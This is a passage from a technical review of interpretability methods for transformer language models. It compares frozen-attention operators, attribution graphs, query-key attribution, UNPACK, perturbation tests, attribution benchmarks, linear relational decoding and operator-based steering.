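The frozen operator leaves out how one token can weaken another's signal through normalisation, just by making the vector longer. Suppose one token contributes (3, 0) to a vector, another contributes (0, 4), and the next layer reads only the first channel. RMSNorm divides the total, (3, 4), by its root mean square of about 3.54, so the next layer receives 0.85. The frozen operator attributes all of this to the first token. Without the second token, the divisor would be 2.12 and the next layer would receive 1.41.

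Normalisation can also cause the opposite error. If (3, 0) is the whole vector, its token gets credit for the full normalised value of 1.41. But halving the vector leaves that value unchanged, because the scale it is divided by halves too.

### The case for studying selection separately

Elhage and colleagues called this approach "freezing attention patterns". They defend it by arguing that a head has two parts that an analyst can study independently. The QK circuit uses queries and keys to select positions, and the OV circuit uses the value and output matrices to move information from them.

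In a one-layer model, both circuits are tables over pairs of tokens. The QK table shows which earlier tokens a head attends to from the current one, and the OV table shows which next tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. Reading the two together explained some of the model's mistakes. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit links "keep" only to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links it only to "mind" and "bay", so the head has no way to match "in" with "mind" or "at" with "bay".

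This is a good argument for freezing attention, as long as the analyst then studies how the model selects positions, which is much harder with more layers. When a later head takes an earlier head's output as a value, the two combine into a virtual attention head, which the frozen operator includes. But an earlier head can also change a later head's queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues note that this effect doesn't reduce to moving information. No product of frozen matrices contains it. It is also more complicated to write down, because a second-layer attention score depends on first-layer attention through both the query and the key.

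### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, also freeze attention patterns and normalisation scales, but divide the computation into smaller pieces. They replace the feed-forward layers with a trained substitute made of units called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they add correction terms so that the modified model's output matches the original's exactly. They acknowledge that the two models may still produce that output by different mechanisms.

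An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output. Each arrow's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the target feature's input with respect to that activation, computed in the frozen model. The weights of the arrows into a feature therefore add up to its input. The graph keeps each feature's activation function as a separate step, so unlike the frozen operator it doesn't collapse into a single matrix.

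The graphs show what information moves between positions but not why it moves. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B, but not to anything that marks 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

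They also changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later. Frozen attention may be part of the reason, but errors in the substitute for the feed-forward layers would have the same effect.

### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanation of attention scores. If the stream at position $i$ is a sum of feature vectors $f_a$ and the stream at position $j$ is a sum of feature vectors $g_b$, the score before the softmax is

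$$e_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_a\sum_b\,(W_Qf_a)\cdot(W_Kg_b),$$

with any normalisation scales frozen and any biases and reconstruction errors included as extra terms. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position that receives the attention.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, heads attended to the word "Sally" partly because of features there that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the heads that mattered most and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

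A model's answer can depend on which heads attend to a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers drew on broadly similar features of the word "banana", but one group of heads attended to it when the colour fitted the fruit and another group did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A frozen operator would credit "banana" for the information these heads moved but omit the colour's role in determining which heads moved it.

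Query-key attribution explains the attention scores but not the weights that the softmax computes from them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that positions compete for attention, so a full explanation may have to show why a head didn't attend elsewhere. To change the model's prediction in the "Aunt Sally" case, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They hypothesise that when some heads stop attending to a position, later heads attend to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which fits this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, removing one head and rerunning the model can understate what that head did in the original run, so there would be reason to measure contributions as well as causal effects.

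*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition between positions for attention. Its method, ACC++, splits a head's input into many small signals, each written by one earlier component in one direction that affects the head's attention scores. For a given position, it uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight itself. It then removes signals, starting with the highest-ranked, and recomputes the softmax each time until the weight falls below a threshold. Without the removed signals, the head would not have attended to that position.

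Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model reads, for example, "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should predict "Alice", the name that occurs only once. An earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation of attention and defined signals less precisely, produced circuits with an average of 639 connections in GPT-2 small and 7,086 in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ reduced these averages to 154 and 215. The removals measure causal effects on single attention weights, so a signal that matters to one head's attention may not matter to the prediction. To check this, Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals from the model, which often changed its performance on the task.

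An explanation of one attention weight needn't hold for other texts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. Query-key attributions on single examples were consistent with a head that does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

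Another head matches rhymes, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It moves information in the same way as a head that copies repeated text and differs only in its queries and keys, the part of the computation that freezing omits.

Some researchers are looking for better units than whole heads for this kind of analysis. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a replacement for attention layers that uses simpler units, few of which are active at once. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include such units and list the feature pairs behind each unit's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for small subspaces of the queries and keys that correspond to concepts,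 such as a word's category.

### Sending credit through queries, keys and values

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) assign part of the output to the vectors that determined where each head attended. Their method, UNPACK, starts from the fact that attention heads and feed-forward layers both compute a weighted sum $\sum_i w_iU_i$. In a head, $U_i$ is the vector that position $i$ supplies and $w_i$ is that position's attention weight. In a feed-forward layer, $U_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes and $w_i$ is the neuron's activation.

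UNPACK gives each component credit for its share of the chosen logit and passes the credit backwards. A component with credit $I$ divides it among its positions or neurons:

$$I_i=I\,\frac{w_i\,(U_i\cdot d)}{\sum_k w_k\,(U_k\cdot d)}.$$

When the credit comes directly from the logit, $d$ is the direction that raises that logit. Further back, $d$ is the direction of the output that the component's layer wrote. A lower limit on the size of the denominator keeps credit from becoming too large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

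A head then sends a third of each position's credit to the earlier components that wrote the query, a third to those that wrote the key and a third to those that wrote the value. The frozen operator follows only the value. In feed-forward layers, the vectors that neurons write are fixed parameters, so credit goes only to the components that supplied each neuron's input.

In the two-token example, 0.4375 of the head's total credit of 3.0625 belongs to position 1, and the frozen operator assigns all of that share to the first token. UNPACK moves a third of it to the query, which comes from the second token, so the totals become 0.29 for the first token and 6.27 for the second. The first token's score is still positive, although removing the token raises the output.

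The token with a zero value vector still gets a score of 0, because its position receives no credit to pass on to its key. UNPACK credits a query or key for what arrived from the selected position, but doesn't subtract what the selection took away from other positions. AttnLRP's softmax rule accounts for this competition to first order. The equal division into thirds is also a convention, and other proportions would give different scores with the same total.

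Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that UNPACK gives no credit to positions that supply nothing. They compared UNPACK with a version that splits a head's credit by attention weight alone. On 50 name-prediction prompts in GPT-2 small, the start marker received 28.9% of the positive credit in that version and was the top token in 32% of the prompts. With UNPACK's rule, the marker's share was 18.8% and it was never the top token. The lower share makes sense if the score measures contribution, but it doesn't show what would happen without the marker.

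### Whether UNPACK's scores predict the effects of removal

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK's scores for connections between components on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later feed-forward layers, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

For attention, a component's score is how much its effect on the attention scores varies across positions, since adding the same amount to every position's attention score leaves the softmax unchanged. For feed-forward layers, the score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs. Within a layer, the rank correlation between these scores and the damage from removing the components averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers, depending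 on the model.

These correlations are high, but each layer's figure comes from only five components. Chen and colleagues picked them to cover the range of scores, and a correlation is easier to find among widely spaced points. Components that write longer vectors would also tend to score higher and do more damage when removed, so vector length alone would be a useful baseline. The test covers only the connection scores, which UNPACK computes before it passes any credit backwards.

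The circuit for predicting names is a better test of the credit. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that carry out the task. They used path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection with its value from another prompt and measures the effect. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads stop them from copying the repeated name. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition, and previous-token heads supply information that the induction heads need.

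Wang and colleagues also established whether these heads act on the queries, keys or values of the heads that follow. Chen and colleagues checked whether UNPACK ranked the same heads highly in the same branch, using 100 prompts and leaving out heads in the model's first layer:

| Connection | Branch | Median rank | Share of cases in which UNPACK found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
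| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK also distinguished between the branches, giving the S-inhibition heads a median rank of only 10 in the keys of the name movers. The frozen operator has no terms for the query and key connections in the table, so an analyst who used it alone would miss how the model suppresses the repeated name at the last step.

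Chen and colleagues also looked for this suppression in the token scores. They compared the credit the second "Bob" receives for predicting "Bob" with the credit a name in the same position receives for predicting itself when no name repeats. After adjusting for the credit that position receives for an unrelated name, repetition reduced the credit by 67% under CP-LRP, which freezes attention weights, 89% under AttnLRP and 109% under UNPACK. So freezing attention didn't hide the suppression completely. They caution that no correct value is known, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a method is better.

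The credit a component receives can differ greatly from what its role in a task would suggest. On average, one head in the first layer (layer 0) received 13.3% of all the credit that the name movers passed back, although it has no named role in the circuit. The S-inhibition head with the most credit received only 1.5%. On matched prompts without a repeated name, the S-inhibition head's share fell to 0.6%, while the layer-0 head's stayed about the same, at 13.6%.

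Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to every prompt whether or not the task is present. The steady credit these components receive shows that their contribution isn't specific to the task, but the model may still depend on it. Two of the layer-0 heads are duplicate-token heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, and their credit also stayed high when the name wasn't repeated.

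This check also requires a second prompt that matches the original but lacks the task. Chen and colleagues had no such prompt for another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. On that task, the components that earlier researchers had identified ranked near tenth on most of the connections tested. These components reached the top four only after Chen and colleagues excluded layer 0 from the ranking.

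## Tests of whether the scores track the model's behaviour

Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK's connection scores by removing components from the model and measuring how much worse it performed. Researchers usually check token scores with a similar perturbation test. They mask input tokens from highest score to lowest and measure how quickly the output changes. If the scores identify the tokens the model depends on, the output should change faster than when tokens are masked in random order.

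The frozen operator is exact at the original input, but that doesn't guarantee a good test result, because every step of the test moves further from that input.

### How a perturbation test works

In the two-token example, the frozen operator gives the tokens scores of 0.4375 and 6.125. If masking a token means setting its embedding to zero, the two possible orders give these outputs:

| Order of masking | Nothing masked | One token masked | Both masked |
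|---|---|---|---|
| Second token first | 6.5625 | 0.768 | 0 |
| First token first | 6.5625 | 6.660 | 0 |

Researchers usually summarise a curve by the area under it. With the share of masked tokens on the horizontal axis and straight lines between the points, the area is 2.02 for the first order and 4.97 for the second. The operator's scores rank the second token highest, which gives the faster fall, so they pass the test.

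The test uses only the order of the scores. Gradient × input and AttnLRP give these two tokens different scores but rank them the same way, so all three methods get the same result. All three also give the first token a positive score even though masking it raises the output, and the test doesn't penalise this.

Tests differ in what they measure. One common choice is the probability of the token or class that the model originally predicted. Another is the logarithm of that probability, for which a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 counts as much as a fall from 0.05 to 0.005. A third is the mean squared change in the final hidden state, the vector from which the model makes its prediction:

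$$\frac1d\,\lVert y-\tilde y\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ is the original vector, $\tilde y$ is the vector after masking and $d$ is their length. This measure needs no target token, but it depends on the scale of the model's vectors, so values for different models aren't comparable.

The hidden state can also change a lot when the prediction hardly changes. Suppose the final vector is (3, 1), where the second entry is the logit of "most" minus the logit of "only". Masking one token changes the vector to (1, 1), a mean squared change of 2, but doesn't affect the preference for "most". Masking another changes it to (3, 0), a mean squared change of only 0.5, but removes the preference.

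Some tests mask the lowest-scoring tokens first, and the better the method, the longer the output should stay stable. Others start from a blank input and restore the highest-scoring tokens one by one.

### TensorLens and combined attention maps

Atad and colleagues masked up to 30% of the input, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and computed the area under the curve. They describe the method in terms of the model's accuracy, but most of their results are for the change in the final hidden state, where a larger area is better. They tested the image models on ImageNet photographs, and BERT and similar models on film reviews.

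The tests compared the operator's scores with those from eight ways of combining attention maps. There were four kinds of single-layer map: plain attention weights, the lengths of the weighted vectors, those lengths with the residual connection and normalisation included, and GlobEnc's version, which also includes the second normalisation. Each kind was combined across layers both by multiplication, as in rollout, and by simple averaging.

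| Model | Operator, score with the output vector | Operator, norm | Best attention baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base (images) | 0.82 | 0.66 | under 0.6 |
| BERT-base | 0.158 | 0.101 | under 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 270M, trained to predict sentiment | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

The results for RoBERTa and the smaller DeiT model followed the same pattern. The score with the output vector was the best by a wide margin in every case, and on Gemma it was twice as good as the best baseline.

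But that score has an advantage in this test because it uses the direction of the final hidden state, and the test measures how much that same vector changes. Neither the norm nor any of the eight baselines uses the final hidden state. On ModernBERT, the norm's lead over the best baseline was only 0.004.

The test may also disadvantage the score with the output vector, because tokens with negative scores come late in the order even though masking one of them could change the hidden state greatly.

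The baselines also leave out the closest earlier methods, DecompX and the 2023 maps by Kobayashi and colleagues, which both include feed-forward layers. Without these comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from including feed-forward layers and how much from reducing vectors to numbers later.

The results were quite different for three decoders that predicted the next token of Wikipedia text. For these models, Atad and colleagues also measured the absolute change in the probability of the originally predicted token, and added the class score to the comparison. The table gives the best result from each group of methods:

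| | Operator (three scores) | Averaging over layers | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, hidden state | 3.708 | 3.708 | 0.306 |
| Pythia-1B, probability | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.044 |
| Pico-570M, hidden state | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| Pico-570M, probability | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| Phi-1.5, hidden state | 0.892 | 0.934 | 0.079 |
| Phi-1.5, probability | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.028 |

The best averaging method equalled or beat the best operator score in all six rows. On the hidden state of Phi-1.5, two averaging methods beat the method of Atad and colleagues, who write that it always came first or second. On these models, then, an analyst could do about as well without computing the operator. The results don't show that averaging is better, because most of the gaps are tiny and no margins of error are given.

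Atad and colleagues suggest that the test is less informative for such models because next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby words. If the last few tokens determine most of the output, every method that ranks them highly will get nearly the same result. Rollout's failure fits this explanation, since in a decoder it favours early tokens regardless of the text.

The Gemma result also fits this explanation. Gemma 3 is a decoder too, but this copy classified the sentiment of whole reviews, which can depend on words anywhere in the text. The operator's scores clearly did better on this task, so the decoder architecture alone doesn't explain the ties. But the test also used a different model and different texts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

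A simple way to check the explanation would be to mask tokens from the end of the text backwards, without using any scores, which none of the eight baselines does. If this did as well as the operator, the Wikipedia test would be useless for choosing among the better methods.

The choice of target may also have made the differences harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues prepared a similar test with GPT-2 small, they found that about two thirds of the model's top predictions were line breaks or punctuation, which become more likely as context is removed. Atad and colleagues measured the absolute change in probability, so such a rise counts as much as a fall.

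### Tests of gradients and relevance propagation

The eight baselines include no gradient or relevance methods, the most obvious alternatives for explaining a prediction. Tests of LRP and its relatives partly fill this gap, because LRP with the identity rule gives the frozen operator's class score.

Ali and colleagues compared CP-LRP with rollout, gradient × input and other methods in 2022, on seven text datasets and two datasets of graphs. For text, they started with a sentence made up entirely of "unknown" tokens, restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the probability of the correct class. Higher is better:

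| Method | Long film reviews | Film-review sentences | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Only attention weights frozen | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Only normalisation scales frozen | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both frozen (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

CP-LRP had the best result on all nine datasets, and did so again in a second test that removed the words or graph nodes with the smallest absolute scores first. In that test, rollout did worse than a random order on images of digits. If rollout is a weak baseline by the standards of 2022, beating it and similar methods is little evidence of how the operator would compare with gradients.

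Most of CP-LRP's advantage over gradient × input came from freezing the normalisation scales. Across the nine datasets, that step alone raised the restoration score by 0.005 to 0.083. Freezing the attention weights as well added only 0.001 to 0.015. On long film reviews and one of the graph datasets, freezing attention weights alone gave slightly worse results than freezing nothing. These results support freezing normalisation much more strongly than freezing attention, which fits the earlier finding that gradient × input loses nearly all its relevance at each normalisation.

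Chen and colleagues later ran a test on GPT-2 small that included both CP-LRP and AttnLRP. They used 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and kept only those for which the model predicted a word with a probability of at least 0.1. Following a procedure from the 2024 AttnLRP paper, they set embeddings to zero in both orders, highest first and lowest first. The result is the area between the two probability curves, which should be positive if the scores are informative:

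| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

CP-LRP is the closest of these methods to the frozen operator, and only the random order did worse. AttnLRP and UNPACK both give credit to queries and keys, so the result suggests that leaving these out can make token scores less useful for predicting the effect of masking. But the test covers only one small model, and the methods also differ in other ways.

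Information Flow Routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, measures how close vectors are to each other, as ALTI does. Its scores are never negative and don't depend on which token the model predicted. Although the test measures the probability of one particular token, Information Flow Routes did almost exactly as well as UNPACK and better than both LRP methods.

The choice of target strongly affects the test results of methods whose scores add up to the target. GPT-2's logits are typically around −100, but only the differences between them affect the prediction. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the raw logit, its scores had a negative sum in 99.5% of cases, and it passed the test on only 6% of sentences. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary raised the pass rate to 99%.

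The frozen operator's class score also adds up to the raw logit, apart from the bias term, so it could fail in the same way. The remedy is to replace the class direction $w_c$ with $w_c-\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average direction over the vocabulary. Atad and colleagues used the uncorrected direction for their three decoders, but the class score did about as well as their other two scores, so the problem doesn't seem to have been as severe in those models.

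### What takes the place of a masked token

A zero vector isn't the embedding of any word, and a text with a third of its words blanked out is unlike anything in a model's training data. The output may therefore change because the input is unusual, rather than because the model has lost information it was using.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for gradient methods. They used six language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, LAMBADA (stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage) and German-to-English translation, with 1,000 passages each. They masked the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct word, so a more negative result is better.

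When they masked tokens with zero vectors, the best of their three Jacobian Scopes significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. They then repeated the test with each model's padding token, a special token that normally fills unused space, in place of the zero vector. The Llama and Qwen models still favoured the Scopes, but the results for the Gemma models changed a great deal:

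| Method | Gemma 3 1B, stories, zero vectors | Same, padding tokens | Gemma 3 4B, translation, zero vectors | Same, padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −0.81 | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Gradient × input | −1.56 | −0.80 | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.64 | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.66 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.48 |
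| Fisher Scope | −1.67 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −0.46 |

On stories with Gemma 3 1B, integrated gradients differs widely from the other four methods with zero vectors, but all five methods are equal with padding tokens. In translation with Gemma 3 4B, Temperature Scope goes from worst of the five to best, and integrated gradients from first to tied for last. The standard errors are at most 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest of these shifts.

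A ranking based on one kind of mask may therefore not hold for another. This applies to the TensorLens results too, and repeating the tests with a second kind of mask would be an easy check.

The LAMBADA results are also relevant to Atad and colleagues' explanation for their decoder results. With zero vectors, every method in Liu and colleagues' test did much better than a random order on LAMBADA, and the methods differed from one another in several models. Next-token prediction can therefore be an informative test when the right word depends on distant context. The frozen operator would be worth testing on the same passages.

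Temperature Scope and Fisher Scope, which ignore the target word, matched or beat the methods designed for it in most of the zero-vector tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens with the most influence on the whole distribution are also the ones likely predictions depend on. A method can do well in these tests without explaining why the model preferred one word to another. To test whether it explains that preference, one could mask tokens and measure the difference between the two words' logits, such as those of "most" and "first".

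### Swapping components between two texts

One way to avoid blank tokens is to take the replacements from a second, ordinary text. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does this with a model's components instead of its input tokens. Each prompt comes with a similar prompt that has a different answer. The tester keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components as they are and gives the others the activations they had on the second prompt. If $m_k$ is the amount by which the logit of the original answer then exceeds that of the other answer, the result is

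$$F(k)=\frac{m_k-m_0}{m_{\text{all}}-m_0},$$

which is 0 with every component replaced and 1 with none replaced. A method's score is the area under $F$ as the share of components kept grows to 100%.

Arora and colleagues used this benchmark in 2026 to compare many attribution methods with their own, Matryoshka Attribution. Their method learns a score $s_H$ for each component $H$ by gradient descent. At every training step, it picks a random number $k$ and gives each component a weight

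$$\alpha_H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_H+c_k)}},$$

with $c_k$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. Each component then outputs a mixture, with weight $\alpha_H$ on its own computation and $1-\alpha_H$ on its activation from the second prompt. The scores change in whatever direction helps the model keep its original answer. Because $k$ varies during training, the result is one ranking for circuits of every size, and each smaller circuit sits inside the larger ones, like the dolls that give the method its name.

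The comparison covered 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. When the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the average scores were as follows:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| RelP with attention weights not frozen | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
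| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

RelP, the closest of these methods to the frozen operator, did better than gradient × input on average but much worse than AttnLRP. On the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.25, about the same as a random order. Letting gradients pass through the queries and keys raised the score to 1.41. This fits the earlier evidence that part of the model's circuit for this task works through queries, which frozen attention omits.

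On the same task, unfreezing attention raised the score from 0.64 to 1.57 in Gemma 2 2B, left it at 0.25 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B. AttnLRP scored at least 1.35 in all four models, so the score seems to depend on how a method handles the softmax and the products in attention, as well as on whether it includes them.

Matryoshka Attribution trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures, which makes its lead less surprising. It also produces one ranking for a whole task, so it can't replace a method that explains a single prediction. Its result is still a useful reference point because it shows that much better rankings exist than the ones gradients and relevance propagation find.

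Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in the benchmark's score. The difference between two logits is unbounded, so $F$ can rise far above 1 for some circuit sizes and offset failures at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits. The benchmark has no measurement between 50% and 100% of components, so a random order that scores 0 until every component is included still gets $\tfrac12\times\tfrac{0+1}{2}=0.25$. They propose a second measure that gives small circuits more weight and records only whether the original answer still has the higher logit. On that measure, Matryoshka Attribution does not consistently beat integrated gradients.

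The benchmark also measured causal effects directly by swapping one component at a time and recording how much the output changed. The better of two versions of this method averaged about 1.15, below AttnLRP. The true effect of each component on its own is therefore not the best guide to which group of components the model needs, because components can be redundant or depend on one another.

The same problem arises with tokens. If a prompt mentions a name twice and either mention is enough for the model to repeat it, masking one changes almost nothing, but masking both changes the answer. A method that scored each mention by its exact individual effect would rank both near the bottom and do badly in a perturbation test.

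## Linear operators that serve more than one input

A perturbation test uses an operator's scores only to rank the tokens of the text it was computed from. A harder test is to apply the operator to a different text and compare the result with the model's output. The frozen operator is exact only at its original input, so its construction doesn't guarantee a match on other texts. Researchers have tried this test, often by averaging matrices from several texts.

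### Relations between words

To continue "Miles Davis plays the", a model must use a relation (plays the instrument) to get from a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a single linear map per relation can replace this step for any subject.

Let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $F(s)$ the final vector from which the model predicts the object. Near an example $s_i$, the Taylor approximation is $F(s_i)+J_i(s-s_i)$, where $J_i$ is the ordinary Jacobian. Hernandez and colleagues averaged this over $n=8$ examples of the relation:

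$$W=\frac1n\sum_iJ_i,\qquad b=\frac1n\sum_i\big(F(s_i)-J_is_i\big),\qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b.$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The factor $\beta$ is greater than 1 because $W$ alone underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the model have the same top token. In GPT-J, it exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. The test used only facts that the model got right and compared only the first token of the object. For other relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO, the linear map approximated the model poorly even though the model gave the correct answers.

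*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains why $\beta$ matters so much. The paper also applies $\beta$ to the Jacobian term in $b$, so the prediction becomes the average of $F(s_i)+\beta J_i(s-s_i)$. The average of the $F(s_i)$ does not depend on the subject $s$. With $\beta=1$ this average dominates, so the map returns much the same object for every subject.

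### Averaging the frozen operator

Atad and colleagues used frozen operators for the same task. For a relation $r$ with $m$ example prompts $X_i$, they average the operators and their bias terms:

$$\widetilde{\mathcal T}_r=\frac1m\sum_i\mathcal T_{X_i},\qquad \widetilde B_r=\frac1m\sum_iB_i.$$

They then applied this mean tensor to a new prompt. The operator has a separate block for each position, so they could average only prompts of equal length. For each relation, they kept the examples with the most common number of tokens.

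The mean tensor resembles the LRE when the subject is one token and the prompts share all their other words. Those words then contribute a constant vector, which leaves an affine function of the subject's embedding $s$. With a single example $s_1$, the function is $F(s_1)+M(s-s_1)$, where $M$ is the frozen block for the subject's position. An LRE with $\beta=1$ has the same form but uses the ordinary Jacobian instead of $M$ to predict the effect of replacing the subject.

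The two-token model can illustrate this. Let the second token, 2, be the fixed wording and the first token the subject. Averaging the frozen operators for subjects 1 and 3 gives (0.894, 2.657). Two new subjects lead to these outputs:

| New subject | Model | Mean frozen operator | Mean Taylor approximation | Average of the two example outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.05 | 7.10 | 6.63 | 7.56 |
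| −1 | 6.84 | 4.42 | 3.60 | 7.56 |

The mean operator does well for a subject between the two examples, but it does much worse than a constant guess for a subject far outside them.

Atad and colleagues tested Pythia-1B with three examples per relation and averaged the results over six random splits of the data. They kept a test item only if the correct object was among the model's top 20 tokens. On most relations, the mean tensor's top token matched the model's more often than the LRE's did. On some, such as the relation between occupations and ages, both methods performed close to random guessing. Atad and colleagues attributed this to the limits of describing the model with linear maps alone.

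The LRE in this comparison was a weak version of the original. Atad and colleagues applied both methods to the input embeddings to treat them equally, but Hernandez and colleagues had designed the LRE for middle layers. When Hernandez and colleagues tried it on embeddings, faithfulness was much lower, because the early layers had not yet added facts about the subject to its vector. The LRE is also at a disadvantage when a name has several tokens. The embedding of "Davis" contains no information about "Miles", so an LRE that uses only the last token can't distinguish Miles Davis from any other Davis, whereas the mean tensor has a block for every token.

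The result shows that frozen operators can carry over to prompts with the same wording and length, and that they did so better than scaled derivatives when both had to span the whole model. It doesn't establish that they beat the LRE at its best layer, but computing frozen operators from that layer onward would show whether they do.

Later work suggests that success depends heavily on the subject's vector. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a faithfulness of 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They averaged Jacobians for the prompt "{} is known for" over other subjects of the same type, applied the average to the subject in question, and recorded how highly the result ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. A linear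 map seems to work when the answer is already prominent in what the model has computed about the subject.

High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a map has captured the specific relation. For 54 of 91 people, the model's first token for their university was "University", which a map can get right without identifying the institution. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations. The maps extracted broad properties, such as the country a city or dish belongs to, and generalised only to relations close in meaning. For relations between forms of a word, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the averaged Jacobian works nearly as well without the bias $b$.

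### Steering with an operator from another phrase

Golden goes further and applies an operator from one phrase to prompts that have nothing to do with it. The phrase is "The Golden Gate", after which the model predicts "Bridge". Golden computes the detached Jacobian $J_i^{+}$ from the embeddings to a layer $i$, about two thirds of the way through the model. For a new prompt, the output $f_i$ of that layer becomes

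$$\tilde f_i=\lambda f_i(x_{\text{new}})+(1-\lambda)\,J_i^{+}(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}},$$

and the remaining layers run as usual. With $\lambda=1$ nothing changes, and smaller values give the operator more weight. Golden needs to compute it only once for each concept.

The paper gives three pilot cases, one per model. Qwen 3 8B normally continued "Here is a painting of the" with "same scene as in the previous question", but with the operator it described the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B described a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

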